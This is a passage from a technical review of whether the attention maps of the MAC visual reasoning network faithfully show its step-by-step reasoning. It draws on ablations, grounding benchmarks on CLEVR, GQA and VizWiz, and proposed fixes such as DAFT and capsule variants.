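Named modules can do better than this. *CLEVR-Ref+* (2019) describes a module network that marks the objects in a CLEVR scene that fit a description, such as "the big blue sphere". It too received the correct programs. The researchers attached its final module, which outlines the selected objects, to each intermediate step and found that nearly all the modules selected the right objects. The exception was Unique, which should simply pass on the one object found so far but seemed to select everything except that object. The next module corrected this and the final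 result was right, but a person who trusted the names would have misread that step.

The difference probably comes partly from the simpler scenes and partly from the training signal. An outline shows which parts of the picture the network got wrong, whereas a true-or-false label gives hardly any guidance about what each module should do. *Neuro-Symbolic VQA* (2021), a review that discusses both experiments, describes the resulting trade-off, in which making modules faithful requires either restricting what they can learn or collecting more labels.

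This also makes the result for the stack network with expert layouts less surprising, because expert layouts supervise which module is chosen but not what it outputs. Subramanian and colleagues supplied the entire program and still got an F1 of 0.11.

### What this implies for MAC's single cell

MAC steps have no names, so a MAC network can't be module-wise unfaithful in the strict sense. But people who read its attention maps name the steps themselves. If a step attends to "left" and "ball", they will naturally conclude that it is finding the ball on the left. That guess has even less support than a module's label, because the MAC cell has no component built for finding things on the left.

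MAC also has a late component much like the expressive count module, because its output unit passes the final memory and the question through learned layers. If a region map spread its weight over several objects, the output unit might still extract the relevant information from the blend, and training would do little to sharpen the map. Later steps could likewise do the work of earlier ones, because every step has its own version of the whole question and nothing in training rewards a network for doing one operation per step. MAC's accuracy is almost the same with four steps as with 12, so the work can evidently be divided among steps in more than one way.

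Two features of MAC should limit the problem. In Subramanian and colleagues' network, the visual vector for each box had already passed through a large model together with the sentence, so it could contain information about what the sentence required. MAC's region vectors normally come from the image alone, so a badly chosen region can't already contain the answer. MAC's basic write unit is also weak, so much of the object selection has to happen in the read unit, where it affects the region maps. The count experiment suggests that such a restriction should encourage informative maps without giving any step a named function.

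Researchers could go further and supervise MAC's region maps directly. The labels are easy to obtain from CLEVR, since its programs specify the correct objects at every stage. It is harder to decide which of MAC's steps should match which operation. A program might need four operations when the network has 12 steps, and MAC has no NoOp module to mark the spare steps, although its optional gate could serve a similar purpose. Fixing the matches in advance would in effect give each step a function, and the network would no longer be learning its own procedure from questions and answers.

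## Whether the attention maps show everything that passes between steps

Even a step with a fixed function would be hard to read if information missing from its attention maps could determine what it does. Each MAC step receives the previous step's memory vector and, if the control unit is recurrent, its control vector. Every step also has access to a summary of the question, the contextual word vectors and the region vectors. Hudson and Manning argue that the question can influence the memory only through attention weights and gates, and the formulas of the basic cell confirm this. But each attention weight applies to a vector, which the map labels with a single word or image patch. If the vector also contains information about other parts of the question or image, the map can mislead even when its weights are exact.

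Several of Hudson and Manning's ablations happen to close one of these hidden routes. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Change to MAC | Trained on all of CLEVR | Trained on 10% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9 | 84.5 |
| Attention over plain word vectors | 98.3 | 61.4 |
| No question at the output unit | 97.8 | 64.7 |
| New memory is just the retrieved vector | 98.2 | 84.5 |
| New memory is a linear function of the retrieved vector | 98.5 | 83.7 |
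| New memory is a gated average of the old memory and the retrieved vector | 99.3 | 83.1 |

With the full training set, none of these changes lowers accuracy by much more than one percentage point. Hudson and Manning made them one at a time, though, so the effect of closing several routes at once is unknown.

### Words that carry other words

A word map doesn't show what a contextual vector has picked up from other words. For example, find[car] can return only the red cars because the phrase was "red car". Subramanian and colleagues measured how much this leakage matters in their module network. Before the language model encoded the sentence, they blanked out every word a module wasn't attending to, so the vector for "car" could no longer contain information from "red".

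Removing the context raised the score for module-wise faithfulness from 0.28 to 0.33 and lowered accuracy from 69.6% to 67.3%. The score rose because the modules found 51% of the boxes they should have selected, up from 39%, although the share of their selections that were correct fell from 37% to 29%. In one example, find[llamas] had selected no llamas, presumably because its input also contained the word "eating" and none of the llamas in the picture were eating. Without the context, it found them. In the network whose find and filter modules had extra supervision, removing context raised faithfulness about twice as much and lowered accuracy less. So context harms readability, but it's far from the only cause of unfaithful modules.

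MAC can evidently do without context if it has enough data, but its much larger loss on the smaller training set suggests that the standard network does use context. *Interpretable Visual Reasoning via Induced Symbolic Space* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes OCCAM, a MAC variant that attends to plain word vectors and to whole objects instead of grid regions. It reached 99.4% on CLEVR with the full training set.

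Contextual vectors weaken Hudson and Manning's suggestion that a person can tell what a step is doing from the words it attends to, because each word's vector also carries information about the words around it. Plain word vectors avoid this problem, but the model performs much worse with them when data is scarce. The separate argument that the question reaches the memory only through probability distributions holds even with contextual vectors.

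A penalty in training might be a good compromise. Tutek and Šnajder, who call the problem "lateral information leakage", tried several ways of keeping contextual vectors close to their own words in text classifiers. One was to join each word's plain vector to its contextual vector. This guarantees that the word itself is represented but removes nothing else, and on four of five tasks, shuffling the attention weights did about as much damage as before. Another was to add this term to the training objective:

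$$\frac{\delta}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert h_t - e_t \rVert^2$$

Here $h_t$ is the contextual vector of word $t$, $e_t$ is its plain vector, $T$ is the number of words and $\delta$ sets the strength of the penalty. On long film reviews, shuffling the weights lowered the F1 score by 13 points without the penalty and by 43 with it, so the penalty made the classifier depend much more on which words had the weight. The penalty itself lowered F1 by only about one point.

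### Vectors too alike to tell apart

Different word maps can also produce almost the same instruction. Suppose two words have the vectors (1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1). Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give a control state of (0.99, 0.91), and swapping the weights gives (0.91, 0.99). The cosine between these control states is about 0.996, where 1 means they point in the same direction. If the word vectors were (1, 0) and (0, 1), the cosine would be only 0.22.

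Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, used conicity to measure how similar an LSTM encoder's states are to one another within a text. Conicity is the average cosine between each state vector and the mean of all the state vectors in the text. It ranged from 0.43 to 0.77 across their tasks, compared with 0.02 to 0.30 for vectors pointing in random directions. On several tasks, shuffling the attention weights hardly changed the output.

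These values are high, but much less extreme than in the two-word example. Conicity was 0.68 on short film reviews, which average about 17 words. If all the vectors have the same length, this corresponds to a cosine of about 0.43 between a typical pair. Swapping weights of 0.9 and 0.1 between two such vectors would change their weighted average substantially, with a cosine of about 0.6 between the old and new averages. Overall similarity therefore can't fully explain why shuffling has so little effect.

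Which word has the attention weight matters only if the words' vectors differ in ways that the rest of the network uses. A classifier that sorts texts into two groups uses only one direction in the space of vectors. On a task of sorting news articles, Tutek and Šnajder passed each word's contextual vector through the output layer by itself, and the average probability of the correct class was 0.89. Nearly any word's vector was enough to classify the article, so it made little difference which one had the weight.

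MAC's control states must direct the read unit to different things at different steps. If all the word vectors looked the same to the read unit, every step would in effect have the same instruction. Hudson and Manning tested a network that used one instruction for all steps, and it was far less accurate than MAC, so MAC's word vectors must differ in ways the read unit can use. Similar vectors are probably a smaller problem for MAC than for the sceptics' classifiers, and they also do not refute the distributions-only argument. Anyone with a trained network could test how much the similarity matters by swapping the weights of two words and measuring how much the region map changes.

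Mohankumar and colleagues offer two remedies if the vectors turn out to be too alike. One removes the part of each new LSTM state that points in the same direction as the sum of the earlier states. The other adds conicity to the training loss, which reduced conicity to between 0.04 and 0.24. Accuracy with the second remedy changed little on most tasks but fell from 63.1% to 58.2% on questions about news articles. On bAbI questions that need one fact, the correlation between attention weights and gradients rose from 0.56 to 0.91. This closer agreement suggests that the attention weights had also become a better guide to individual words, although vectors that point in different directions could still each contain information about the whole sentence.

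### Regions that describe their surroundings

A region vector in MAC covers far more of the picture than the square that an attention map highlights. The picture is 224 pixels wide and divided into 14 columns of regions, so each column is 16 pixels wide. According to *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field* (2021), one output of ResNet-101 can depend on an area 971 pixels wide. MAC takes its vectors from an earlier layer, where the same calculation gives a width of about 800 pixels. Every region vector can therefore, in principle, contain information from anywhere in the picture.

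In practice, nearby pixels matter most. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) shows that influence falls off roughly like a bell curve and is concentrated in a fraction of the possible area. *Dead Pixel Test* gives the standard deviation of that curve as about 60 pixels for the whole of ResNet-101. With that spread, only about 1% of the influence on a region vector comes from its own 16-pixel square. The spread at MAC's earlier layer should be smaller, but even at 40 pixels the share would be only 2.5%. MAC's two trainable image layers then mix in more information from neighbouring regions.

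The red cylinder's vector in Hudson and Manning's example could thus easily include information about the green ball beside it. Wang and colleagues deliberately gave their variant more of this information by adding a summary of the whole image at every location, so that each object's vector could encode its relations to other objects. Accuracy rose from 99.0% to 99.4%.

The distributions-only argument still holds here too, because the region vectors do not depend on the question. But there is weaker support for the inference people most want to draw from a sequence of maps, that the second step depended on what the first had found.

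A designer could close the route by giving the network a list of objects, each described only by its own properties and position. Wang and colleagues did part of this by replacing each object's vector with a list of concepts, such as "red", "cube" and "small", and its relations to every other object. With eight steps, accuracy fell only from 98.6% to 97.9%, and errors became easier to trace. For example, when the network missed a large matte cube behind a brown cylinder, the list of predicted relations wrongly placed the cube in front. A person can read what went into the vectors, but the route remains open because the lists still include each object's relations to the others, and the layers that turn the lists into vectors combine information from all the objects.

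Replacing ResNet-101 with a more modern image network could make the attention maps even less reliable. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) reports that large vision transformers store information about the whole image in redundant background patches, and it proposes extra vectors, called registers, to hold that information instead. *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (2026) finds that registers reduce the problem without removing its cause, which it attributes partly to training on whole-image labels. *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing* (2026) still treats the problem as unsolved at large scales. A MAC network that used patch vectors from these transformers might attend to a bare patch of floor and retrieve information about the whole scene.

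### Faint weights

Regions that look dark on an attention map can also pass on information that the map doesn't show. Suppose one region has a weight of 0.6 and the other 195 share the remaining 0.4 equally. Each of those 195 has about a three-hundredth of the brightest region's weight and would look black on a heat map, but together they make up 40% of the retrieved vector. The details that differ between them tend to average out, while anything they have in common, such as information about the scene as a whole, adds up.

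This weakens the case for relying on pictures of the attention weights, though it does not affect an argument about the exact weights. The easiest remedy is to print next to each map the total weight that falls outside the highlighted area, which does not reduce accuracy.

Another approach is to replace softmax with a function that can give weights of exactly zero, such as sparsemax. For scores of 0, 1 and 2, sparsemax gives weights of 0, 0 and 1, whereas softmax gives every score some weight. In *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) tested such functions on text classifiers and found no benefit for interpretability. Each contextual vector still drew on many words. For recurrent encoders, the entropy score for this influence ranged from 0.68 to 0.93, where 0 means a single word has all the influence and 1 means every word has an equal share. As the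 attention became sparser, it agreed less with measures of how much each word mattered. Meister and colleagues suspect that sparser attention leads the network to spread information across its contextual vectors.

MAC has less room to respond in this way on the image side, because ResNet-101 stays fixed during training and the two trainable layers combine information only from regions up to two away in each direction. Newer results from language models are also more encouraging. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes several attempts to make attention sparse through training. One of them, *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025), examined how a model gets from "large" to its opposite, "small". In the sparse model, five attention components carried 80% of the direct influence of "large" on that answer, while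 the corresponding analysis of the ordinary model was much more complicated. This result doesn't contradict Meister and colleagues, because it comes from tracing causes through a network with more tools than an attention map.

### The question at the output unit

The distributions-only argument fails for the network as a whole because the output unit receives the question vector directly, and no attention map covers this path.

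When Hudson and Manning removed the control unit, the network still answered just over half of the questions correctly, which suggests how much the output unit can do by itself. They describe this network as having no access to the question, but its output unit must still have received it, because otherwise the network would have given the same answer to every question about a picture and could hardly have been right half the time. So a network can answer about half of the questions correctly with the question and a memory that takes no account of it. An LSTM that has only the question gets 46.8%. The rest of MAC's accuracy depends on retrieving the right information from the image.

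Removing the question from the output unit closes the path, and accuracy on the full training set falls only to 97.8%. This is surprisingly high because, in the basic cell, two questions with identical region maps leave identical memories, and an output unit without the question would have to give both the same answer. To answer "red" when asked for a ball's colour and "rubber" when asked for its material, the network therefore has to produce different region maps for the same ball.

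If Hudson and Manning ran this ablation with the basic write unit, as seems likely, the network must have learned to encode the requested property in the regions it attends to. For instance, it might put some weight on an otherwise irrelevant part of the picture whenever a question is about material. A person looking at the map would then see attention to something not mentioned in the question.

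Networks do learn codes like this, which Bai, Liang and colleagues (2020) call combinatorial shortcuts in *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?*. They added four letters, A, B, C and D, to every film review in a dataset and trained a network to classify the reviews as positive or negative. The network computed its attention weights from the whole review but could attend only to the four letters and the review's first five words. The letters contained no information about the film, but the network put 68.0% of its weight on A for positive reviews, and 93.5% on the four letters for negative ones, nearly all of it on B, C and D. The choice of letter passed the answer to the rest of the network.

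Closing the direct path therefore makes the maps a more complete record but quite possibly a less readable one. It seems better to keep the path and make it visible. The output unit could receive one more control state instead of the full question vector, and that state's attention map over the question words would show whether the unit was using "colour" or "material". This would work best with plain word vectors, since a contextual vector could bring back the rest of the question.

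Even plain word vectors wouldn't rule out a code in the word maps, because the control unit computes its weights from a summary of the whole question, much as Bai and colleagues' classifier computed its weights from the whole review. A little weight on "the" could come to mean "this is a counting question". One remedy from Bai and colleagues is to train the rest of the network with random attention weights, so that it can't learn a code, then freeze it and train only the attention. That would be hard to apply to MAC, because random maps at every step would also destroy the sequence of results that the read and write units have to learn from.

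### What the memory carries

*Learning the meanings of function words from grounded language* describes MAC's memory state as a weighted distribution over the regions of the image. That description fits what a single step retrieves, but the standard cell's memory also contains whatever remains from earlier steps.

The description does fit a simpler version of the network, in which the write unit discards the old memory and keeps only the retrieved vector. Each memory state is then exactly the average that its region map describes, so the last region map accounts for everything the image contributes to the answer, apart from whatever the region vectors themselves contain. This version still scores 98.2% with the full training set and matches the standard network when trained on 10% of the data.

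As in Marois and colleagues' simplified cell, earlier steps then matter only by influencing later region maps, so the network can't keep one object in memory unchanged while it searches for another. To compare two objects, it has to attend to both at the last step, or compare them while scoring regions and let the result affect where it attends. The small loss in performance suggests that CLEVR rarely requires more.

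The gated version may be the best bargain of all, at 99.3%. Its memory is an average of the old memory and the newly retrieved vector, with no matrices in between. If the gate is a single number $g_i$, the share of old memory kept at step $i$, a person could draw an exact map of what the memory contains:

$$M_{i,h,w} = g_i\, M_{i-1,h,w} + (1 - g_i)\, rv_{i,h,w}$$

Here $M_{i,h,w}$ is the total weight of a region in the memory after step $i$, starting from zero. Suppose step 2 puts a weight of 0.8 on a cube and the gate keeps half of the old memory at every step. The cube's contribution from step 2 is then 0.4 after that step, 0.2 after step 3 and 0.1 after step 4. Such a map would show when the network still had one object in memory while finding another, which neither of MAC's usual maps can show. The question could still affect the memory through the gate, but the display could include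 the gate's value. A single map would not be enough with the published code's default of 512 separate gate values, because each entry of the memory would need its own map.

The memory therefore weakens the case that the standard cell is transparent, but it is the easiest to fix of the routes that carry information the attention maps don't show. Unlike the other changes, simplifying the memory barely reduces performance, even with little training data.

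None of this establishes what a standard MAC network carries from step to step, because a retrained network can learn to do without something the original relies on. A more direct test would be a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict, say, the colour of the object found at step 2 from the memory state at step 6. If the classifier succeeds on new questions, the memory still contains that colour. Such probes are hard to find for MAC.

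Wang and colleagues come closest to examining OCCAM's memory, though their aim was to extract concepts from the model. They fed chosen inputs to the trained read and write units. To test "left", they wrote a single object into the memory, used the word "left" as the control state, and recorded the scores that the read unit gave the other objects. The scores formed two clusters, one for objects to the left of the stored one and one for the rest. The clusters for relations overlapped somewhat, partly because some pairs are ambiguous, such as two objects at the same depth when the word is "front". From these scores and similar ones for words like "red", they recovered CLEVR's full set of concepts without error.

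This is good evidence that a memory state can hold an object's position in a form that the next step can use. It also shows that a single plain word can work as an instruction. However, these memories were artificial and held only one object. After six steps of a real question, a standard cell's memory contains a blend of everything retrieved, and the test doesn't show how much of it the read unit can still use.

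Another approach is to have the network answer before the last step. *A Dataset and Architecture for Visual Reasoning with a Working Memory* (2018) describes a different network that scored 96.8% on CLEVR and produces a word at every step. Training rewarded only the last word, but in the example shown, the earlier words also made sense as intermediate results. Someone could do the same with MAC by passing each memory state to the output unit. A sensible sequence of answers would be informative, but a meaningless one would be hard to interpret because MAC's output unit learns to read only the final memory. The standard write unit multiplies older information by a matrix at every step, so an early memory might contain the right object in a form the output unit was not trained to read.

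## Whether the maps point at the right words and objects

Researchers can test MAC's region maps without the probe needed to read its memory, by using labelled pictures to check whether the attention falls on the right objects. Several groups have done this for whole datasets, which gives much better evidence than a few selected maps. Their results depend heavily on how the network receives the image and on how closely a map has to match an object to count as correct.

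### Attention summed over the right region

*GQA* (Hudson and Manning, 2019) defines a grounding score for networks that use attention. Each question in the dataset is linked to the part of the photograph that the question or its answer refers to. A network's score on a question is the total attention weight it puts on that part, and its overall score is the average over all questions. If a question is about a cup, and the network gives weights of 0.5 and 0.2 to two regions on the cup, it scores 70%.

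A MAC network with four steps scored 82.24%. BottomUp, a network that attends to the photograph only once and has no separate control and memory states, scored 78.47%, so the separation probably accounts for only a few points.

The format of the image matters far more. Both networks used object features, meaning that a separately trained detector first draws boxes around likely objects and the network attends to those boxes. With spatial features, which give the network one vector per square of a regular grid, the score was only about 43%. Khan, Kuehne and colleagues (2021), in *Found a Reason for me?*, got a similar 41.68% for the last step of a four-step MAC with spatial features, and 30.34% averaged over all four steps.

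Hudson and Manning attribute the gap to the coarse grid. Hugging Face's copy of the scoring script, *eval gqa*, assumes a grid of 7 by 7 squares by default, so each square covers about 2% of the photograph. One square may contain half a cup, some table and a sleeve, and the network can't attend to the cup without the rest.

The detector also helps locate the object, because it has already discarded much of the background. Suppose a cup fills 5% of a photograph and four of the detector's 20 boxes lie on it. A network that gave everything equal weight would score about 5% on the grid but 20% on the boxes. Hudson and Manning don't report the equal-weight score for either format, so it is unclear how much of the 82% is due to MAC's attention rather than the detector. The favourable result applies to MAC with a detector, whereas the original CLEVR network attends to a grid.

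Stanford's evaluation page for GQA warns that one set of object features can give "false" scores on the validation questions, because the detector was trained on some of the validation pictures. MAC's 82.24% comes from the test questions instead.

### Boxes around the answer

CLEVR allows a cleaner test because its programs specify which objects matter. Khan and colleagues generated about 150,000 new test questions, called CLEVR-Answers, with rough boxes around the objects that the last operation of each program uses. For "What color is the cube behind the cylinder?", only the cube has a box.

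To compare a map with these boxes, they turned the map into boxes too. After some processing of the map, they kept the regions with a value above 0.5 and counted each connected patch as one detected object. They then measured how well a detected box fits a true one in two ways:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\text{shared area}}{\text{area of the detected box}} \qquad \text{IoU} = \frac{\text{shared area}}{\text{area covered by either box}}$$

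A detected box counts as correct if it scores above 0.5, whether the measure is overlap or intersection over union (IoU). Suppose the true box covers 3 by 3 grid squares and the detected box covers 2 by 2 squares inside it. The overlap is 4/4, or 1, which passes, but the IoU is 4/9, or 0.44, which fails. F1 then summarises the matches, as in Subramanian and colleagues' test of named modules.

MAC might attend to the right objects at any step, so Khan and colleagues mainly reported results for the step with the best F1. All figures in the table are percentages.

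| Network | Steps | Accuracy | Overlap F1, best step | IoU F1, best step | IoU F1, last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAC | 4 | 97.70 | 34.55 | 19.73 | 9.25 |
| MAC | 6 | 98.00 | 38.24 | 16.42 | 6.73 |
| MAC | 12 | 98.54 | 37.27 | 11.57 | 3.62 |
| MAC with capsules | 4 | 96.79 | 57.23 | 29.71 | 15.77 |
| MAC with capsules | 6 | 98.02 | 60.31 | 36.07 | 17.41 |
| MAC with capsules | 12 | 97.88 | 66.19 | 35.62 | 12.86 |
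| Stack network, expert layouts | 9 | 96.18 | 59.12 | 42.11 | 32.96 |

As MAC gets more steps, its accuracy rises slightly but its IoU score falls by almost half, even though there are more steps from which to pick the best. With 12 steps, fewer than 9% of the boxes from the best step matched an answer object.

The overlap scores don't fall, which makes this decline less alarming. A detected box that passes on overlap but fails on IoU lies mostly inside the object and is too small. The longer networks may therefore just highlight smaller parts of the right objects, which a person could read easily enough. Khan and colleagues suggest instead that the maps of their own 12-step variant become larger, but this is hard to reconcile with their definition of overlap.

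The last column is more worrying because the last map fits the true boxes less than half as well as the best map. The boxes mark the objects used at the end of the program, so one would expect the last map to fit them best. A likely reason it doesn't is that the network can retrieve an object early and keep it in memory. Anyone who uses the last map to find the object an answer is based on will often pick the wrong one.

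The test also penalizes networks that work step by step. The question "Are there more green blocks than shiny cubes?" has true boxes around both groups, so a network that attends to the blocks at one step and the cubes at the next can match only one group on any single map. The stack network's scores fit this explanation, with an IoU F1 of 36.40 on comparisons of numbers and 51.36 on questions about an object's properties.

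The stack network points much better than MAC overall. Its named functions may explain this, but so may its training, since Khan and colleagues gave it expert layouts while MAC had only the answers. Their comparison doesn't include a stack network trained without layouts, so it can't separate the effect of the modules from that of the extra supervision.

### Better maps from capsules

Khan and colleagues' remedy needs no extra labels. They replaced MAC's region vectors with capsules, small groups of numbers. Each capsule has an activation that indicates whether a particular kind of thing is present, and a 4 by 4 matrix that describes its properties. At every step, the control state produces a softmax weight for each type of capsule. If the instruction concerns blue spheres, capsules for other things should get weights near zero, and the read unit works with the rest. With six steps, this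 more than doubled MAC's IoU score without reducing accuracy.

This improvement has a drawback that Khan and colleagues don't discuss. The control state now rescales parts of the region vectors, and if the read unit averages these rescaled vectors, as the description suggests, two questions can produce identical region maps but different memories. Part of the structural argument for transparency therefore no longer applies to this variant. A display could include the capsule weights, but someone would first have to work out what each type of capsule represents.

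Khan and colleagues noticed that the ordinary MAC, when tested on photographs, often attended to the corners of the picture at intermediate steps and reached the relevant object only at the end. In one case, it "never attended to the correct object yet somehow produces the correct answer". It may have guessed from the question, or the regions it attended to may have carried information about the object. Attention to the corners may be harmless, since the model must attend to something at every step, even when there is nothing useful to do.

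The word maps in these examples are not much better. When asked what the green item of furniture is called, MAC gave most of its attention to "is" at the third step and "what" at the fourth. This is only one example, though, and neither GQA's grounding score nor the box test measures whether MAC attends to the right words, since both concern image regions.

### Different paths from different training runs

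Kim and Lee measured how much the word maps change from step to step, but not whether the maps are right. They trained each network five times from different random starting weights. For the question about green blocks and shiny cubes, they show five 12-step MAC networks with similar accuracy whose word maps differ greatly.

The maps can still be faithful despite this variation, because the networks may have learned different procedures, and faithful maps would then differ too. But the variation limits what a person can learn from one trained network. The examples in which MAC works backwards from the end of the question may show a tendency of that particular network rather than of the design.

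One of these networks also moved around a lot. The word with the most attention changed from "cubes" to "there", "green" and "than", then alternated between "green" and "shiny", for a sequence of nine words in all. Kim and Lee generalise this kind of count into a measure called the total length of transition (TLT). For a network with $p$ steps and word maps $cv_1, \dots, cv_p$, it is

$$\text{TLT} = \sum_{i=1}^{p-1} \text{JSD}(cv_i, cv_{i+1})$$

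JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares two sets of weights $x$ and $y$:

$$\text{JSD}(x, y) = \frac{1}{2} \sum_s \left( x_s \log_2 \frac{2x_s}{x_s + y_s} + y_s \log_2 \frac{2y_s}{x_s + y_s} \right)$$

It is 0 if the two maps are identical and 1 if they have no word in common, so the TLT of a four-step network can't exceed 3. Suppose one step puts all its weight on "cube" and the next divides it equally between "cube" and "ball". Then

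$$\text{JSD} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\log_2 \tfrac{2}{1.5} + 0.5 \log_2 \tfrac{1}{1.5} + 0.5 \log_2 \tfrac{1}{0.5}\right) = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.415 - 0.292 + 0.5) = 0.31$$

Here are the totals for three short paths:

| Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | TLT |
|---|---|---|---|
| cube | ball | cube | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| cube | cube | ball | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| cube | half cube, half ball | ball | 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62 |

The bottom two paths start and end at the same points, but the gradual one has a much lower TLT. If the network made the same change in four equal parts, its TLT would be only 0.37. A low TLT can therefore reflect gradual movement as well as the absence of detours, and a step that blends two words isn't obviously easier to read than a clean jump.

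### Making attention move continuously

Kim and Lee's modification of MAC is called Dynamics of Attention for Focus Transition (DAFT). The ordinary network, in the version they used, computes new word scores at every step without reference to the previous ones. DAFT starts with a score of zero for every word and learns how fast each score should change at every moment. If $a(t)$ stands for the word scores at time $t$ and $f$ for the learned rate of change, the scores at the next step are

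$$a(t_1) = a(t_0) + \int_{t_0}^{t_1} f(a(t), t)\, dt$$

The rate $f$ also depends on the question. A standard numerical solver computes the integral by adding up many small changes. If the score for "cube" rises at a constant rate of 3 per step, it passes through 1.5 halfway and reaches 3 at the end. Softmax then turns the scores into weights, and the rest of the cell works as before.

With four steps, DAFT reduced the average TLT from 2.06 to 1.62, while accuracy went from 98.6% to 98.9%. The drop in TLT is large compared with the variation between runs, but the accuracy gain is less certain because each figure has a margin of 0.2 points. On the blocks-and-cubes question, all five 12-step DAFT networks attended to "shiny cubes" and then "green blocks", so the order no longer depended on the starting weights. Answering took 23% longer with the faster of two solvers that gave these results.

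Accuracy depends on how the path is shortened. When Kim and Lee added TLT to the training objective as a penalty, accuracy fell significantly at every strength they tried. Accuracy also fell when they added each step's scores to the previous ones without the finer solver, and the network's attention changed only in the last few steps.

Kim and Lee treat a low TLT as a proxy for interpretability, because people find simpler descriptions easier to understand. This is reasonable up to a point, since a network whose word maps change less gives the read unit a less varied series of instructions. TLT also varies across question types as one would expect. Comparisons have the longest paths and questions about a single property have the shortest, with and without DAFT.

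But a shorter path isn't necessarily more faithful. TLT depends only on the attention weights, so a network that attended to "the" at every step would have a perfect score of zero, even if information from the question reached the answer by another route. A shorter path may also leave every contextual word vector as ambiguous as before. Kim and Lee didn't test whether people understood the smoother maps better, or whether changing the maps would alter the answers.

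Kim and Lee motivate DAFT with an example in which every cube in the picture is brown, so a network could skip the search for the cylinder that the question mentions. Neither DAFT nor MAC can take this shortcut, because their word scores don't depend on the picture.

### More steps or readable steps

In both sets of measurements, longer MAC networks are harder to follow. Their region maps fit the answer objects less well, as measured by IoU, and their word maps shift more. Stanford NLP's *mac network*, the guide to the official code, says longer networks tend to learn faster, so a developer has some reason to prefer them.

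Adding steps improves accuracy only slightly in absolute terms. In Khan and colleagues' runs, going from four steps to 12 added 0.84 percentage points, though this removed more than a third of the errors. Kim and Lee found that accuracy levelled off at about 99.0% with eight steps, and that 12 steps took 28% more time. Following Hudson and Manning's advice on network length for visualisation therefore sacrifices very little accuracy. Hu and colleagues' human study used 12 steps, the length with the worst IoU in Khan and colleagues' results.

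A likely cause of the conflict is that training rewards only the final answer. Kim and Lee argue that four steps are enough for CLEVR. If so, a 12-step network has many more steps than it needs, and training doesn't reward it for using them in an orderly way. The conflict seems avoidable, because DAFT's TLT hardly grows as steps are added, and the capsule network's maps are more accurate with six steps than with four. But both methods add something to the separation of control from memory, so separation alone evidently doesn't keep the steps of longer networks orderly.

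### Photographs taken by blind people

*Grounding Answers for Visual Questions Asked by Visually Impaired People* (Chen, Anjum and Gurari, 2022) tested grounding under more realistic conditions. Its dataset, VizWiz-VQA-Grounding, has almost 10,000 questions that blind people asked about photographs they had taken, such as what is in a box. For each question, a person outlined the area that contains the answer. Chen and colleagues tested the last-step map from Khan and colleagues' capsule version of MAC, and averaged the IoU directly instead of counting matches.

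| Training data for MAC with capsules | Average IoU | Average IoU when the answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| VizWiz | 27.43% | 32.8% |
| VQA-v2 (ordinary photographs) | 17.42% | 19.58% |
| CLEVR | 15.31% | 10.98% |
| GQA | 12.56% | 17.77% |

Good grounding apparently doesn't transfer well from one kind of picture to another. The network trained on CLEVR pointed less accurately on the questions it answered correctly than it did on average, but it answered only 60 of the 2,373 test questions correctly, so the difference may be due to chance.

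Even the best network that Chen and colleagues tested had a lower average IoU than a program would get by highlighting the whole photograph every time. Such a program would average about 33%, because blind photographers often fill the picture with the thing they are asking about, and the reported averages imply that the correct area covers about a third of the photograph.

MAC with capsules had the most accurate maps but did not answer the most questions correctly. LXMERT, a transformer trained on the same data, had an average IoU of only 22.09% but answered 906 questions correctly, compared with 352 for MAC with capsules. Chen and colleagues suspect that much of the success of networks like LXMERT comes from learned biases unrelated to the relevant part of the picture. They may be right, but LXMERT's attention weights can't establish this, because the test averages the network's many sets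 of weights into a single map.

### Right-looking maps and wrong answers

Recent tests of vision-language models, which take in images as well as text, show that a good map can reveal little about whether the answer is right. In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) used pictures in which people had marked the evidence for the answer. In several families of models, the deeper layers gave much more attention to this evidence than to the rest of the picture, even when the answer was wrong. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) similarly describes how a model can attend to the legs of a three-legged dog and still miscount them, apparently because it relies on what it has learned about dogs.

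*Mind's Eye* (2026), a benchmark of multiple-choice visual puzzles, reports a correlation of 0.34 between models' attention to the correct option and answering correctly. But even in the quarter of cases with the most attention on the correct option, models were right only 35.7% of the time. People were right more than 80% of the time.

How focused a map looks may reveal even less. *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (2026) describes a model that focused sharply on a dog but failed to recognise its clearly visible collar. In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models*, Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) studied three fairly small open models and found almost no correlation between how sharp their attention was and whether their answers were correct. Masking the most attended patches did reduce accuracy, so the attention mattered to the computation. These models mix text and image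 far more than MAC does, so the numbers don't apply to it directly.

A map can get a low grounding score and still be faithful. Suppose MAC answers "brown" by attending to the wrong one of two brown cubes. The map gets a grounding score of zero, yet it correctly shows where the colour came from. Or suppose MAC attends to a patch of floor beside the right cube, and the vector for that patch encodes the cube's colour. A bounding-box test would count this as a mistake, although the map highlights the region the network used.

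A high score can overstate MAC's grounding, because the score would be the same if the network ignored what it retrieved. MAC might attend to the right cube at the last step after earlier steps have already put the answer in memory, or the output unit might rely mainly on the question. For this reason, Reich, Putze and Schultz (2023), in *Measuring Faithful and Plausible Visual Grounding in VQA*, argue that choosing sensible reference objects makes a grounding score plausible but not faithful. They tested faithfulness by removing objects from the input, and found that MAC's answers depended on the relevant objects in the expected way for only 22.59% of GQA questions.

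## Whether changing a step changes the answer

Reich and colleagues changed the network's input and checked whether its answer changed, which grounding scores do not measure. This kind of intervention is the most direct way to distinguish a faithful map from a merely plausible one.

Suppose two MAC networks produce the same attention maps, first of a cylinder and then of the cube behind it, but only one used the cylinder to find the cube. People would rate the maps equally clear, and any grounding score would be the same for both. But if someone hides the cylinder at the first step, only the network that relied on it should fail to find the cube.

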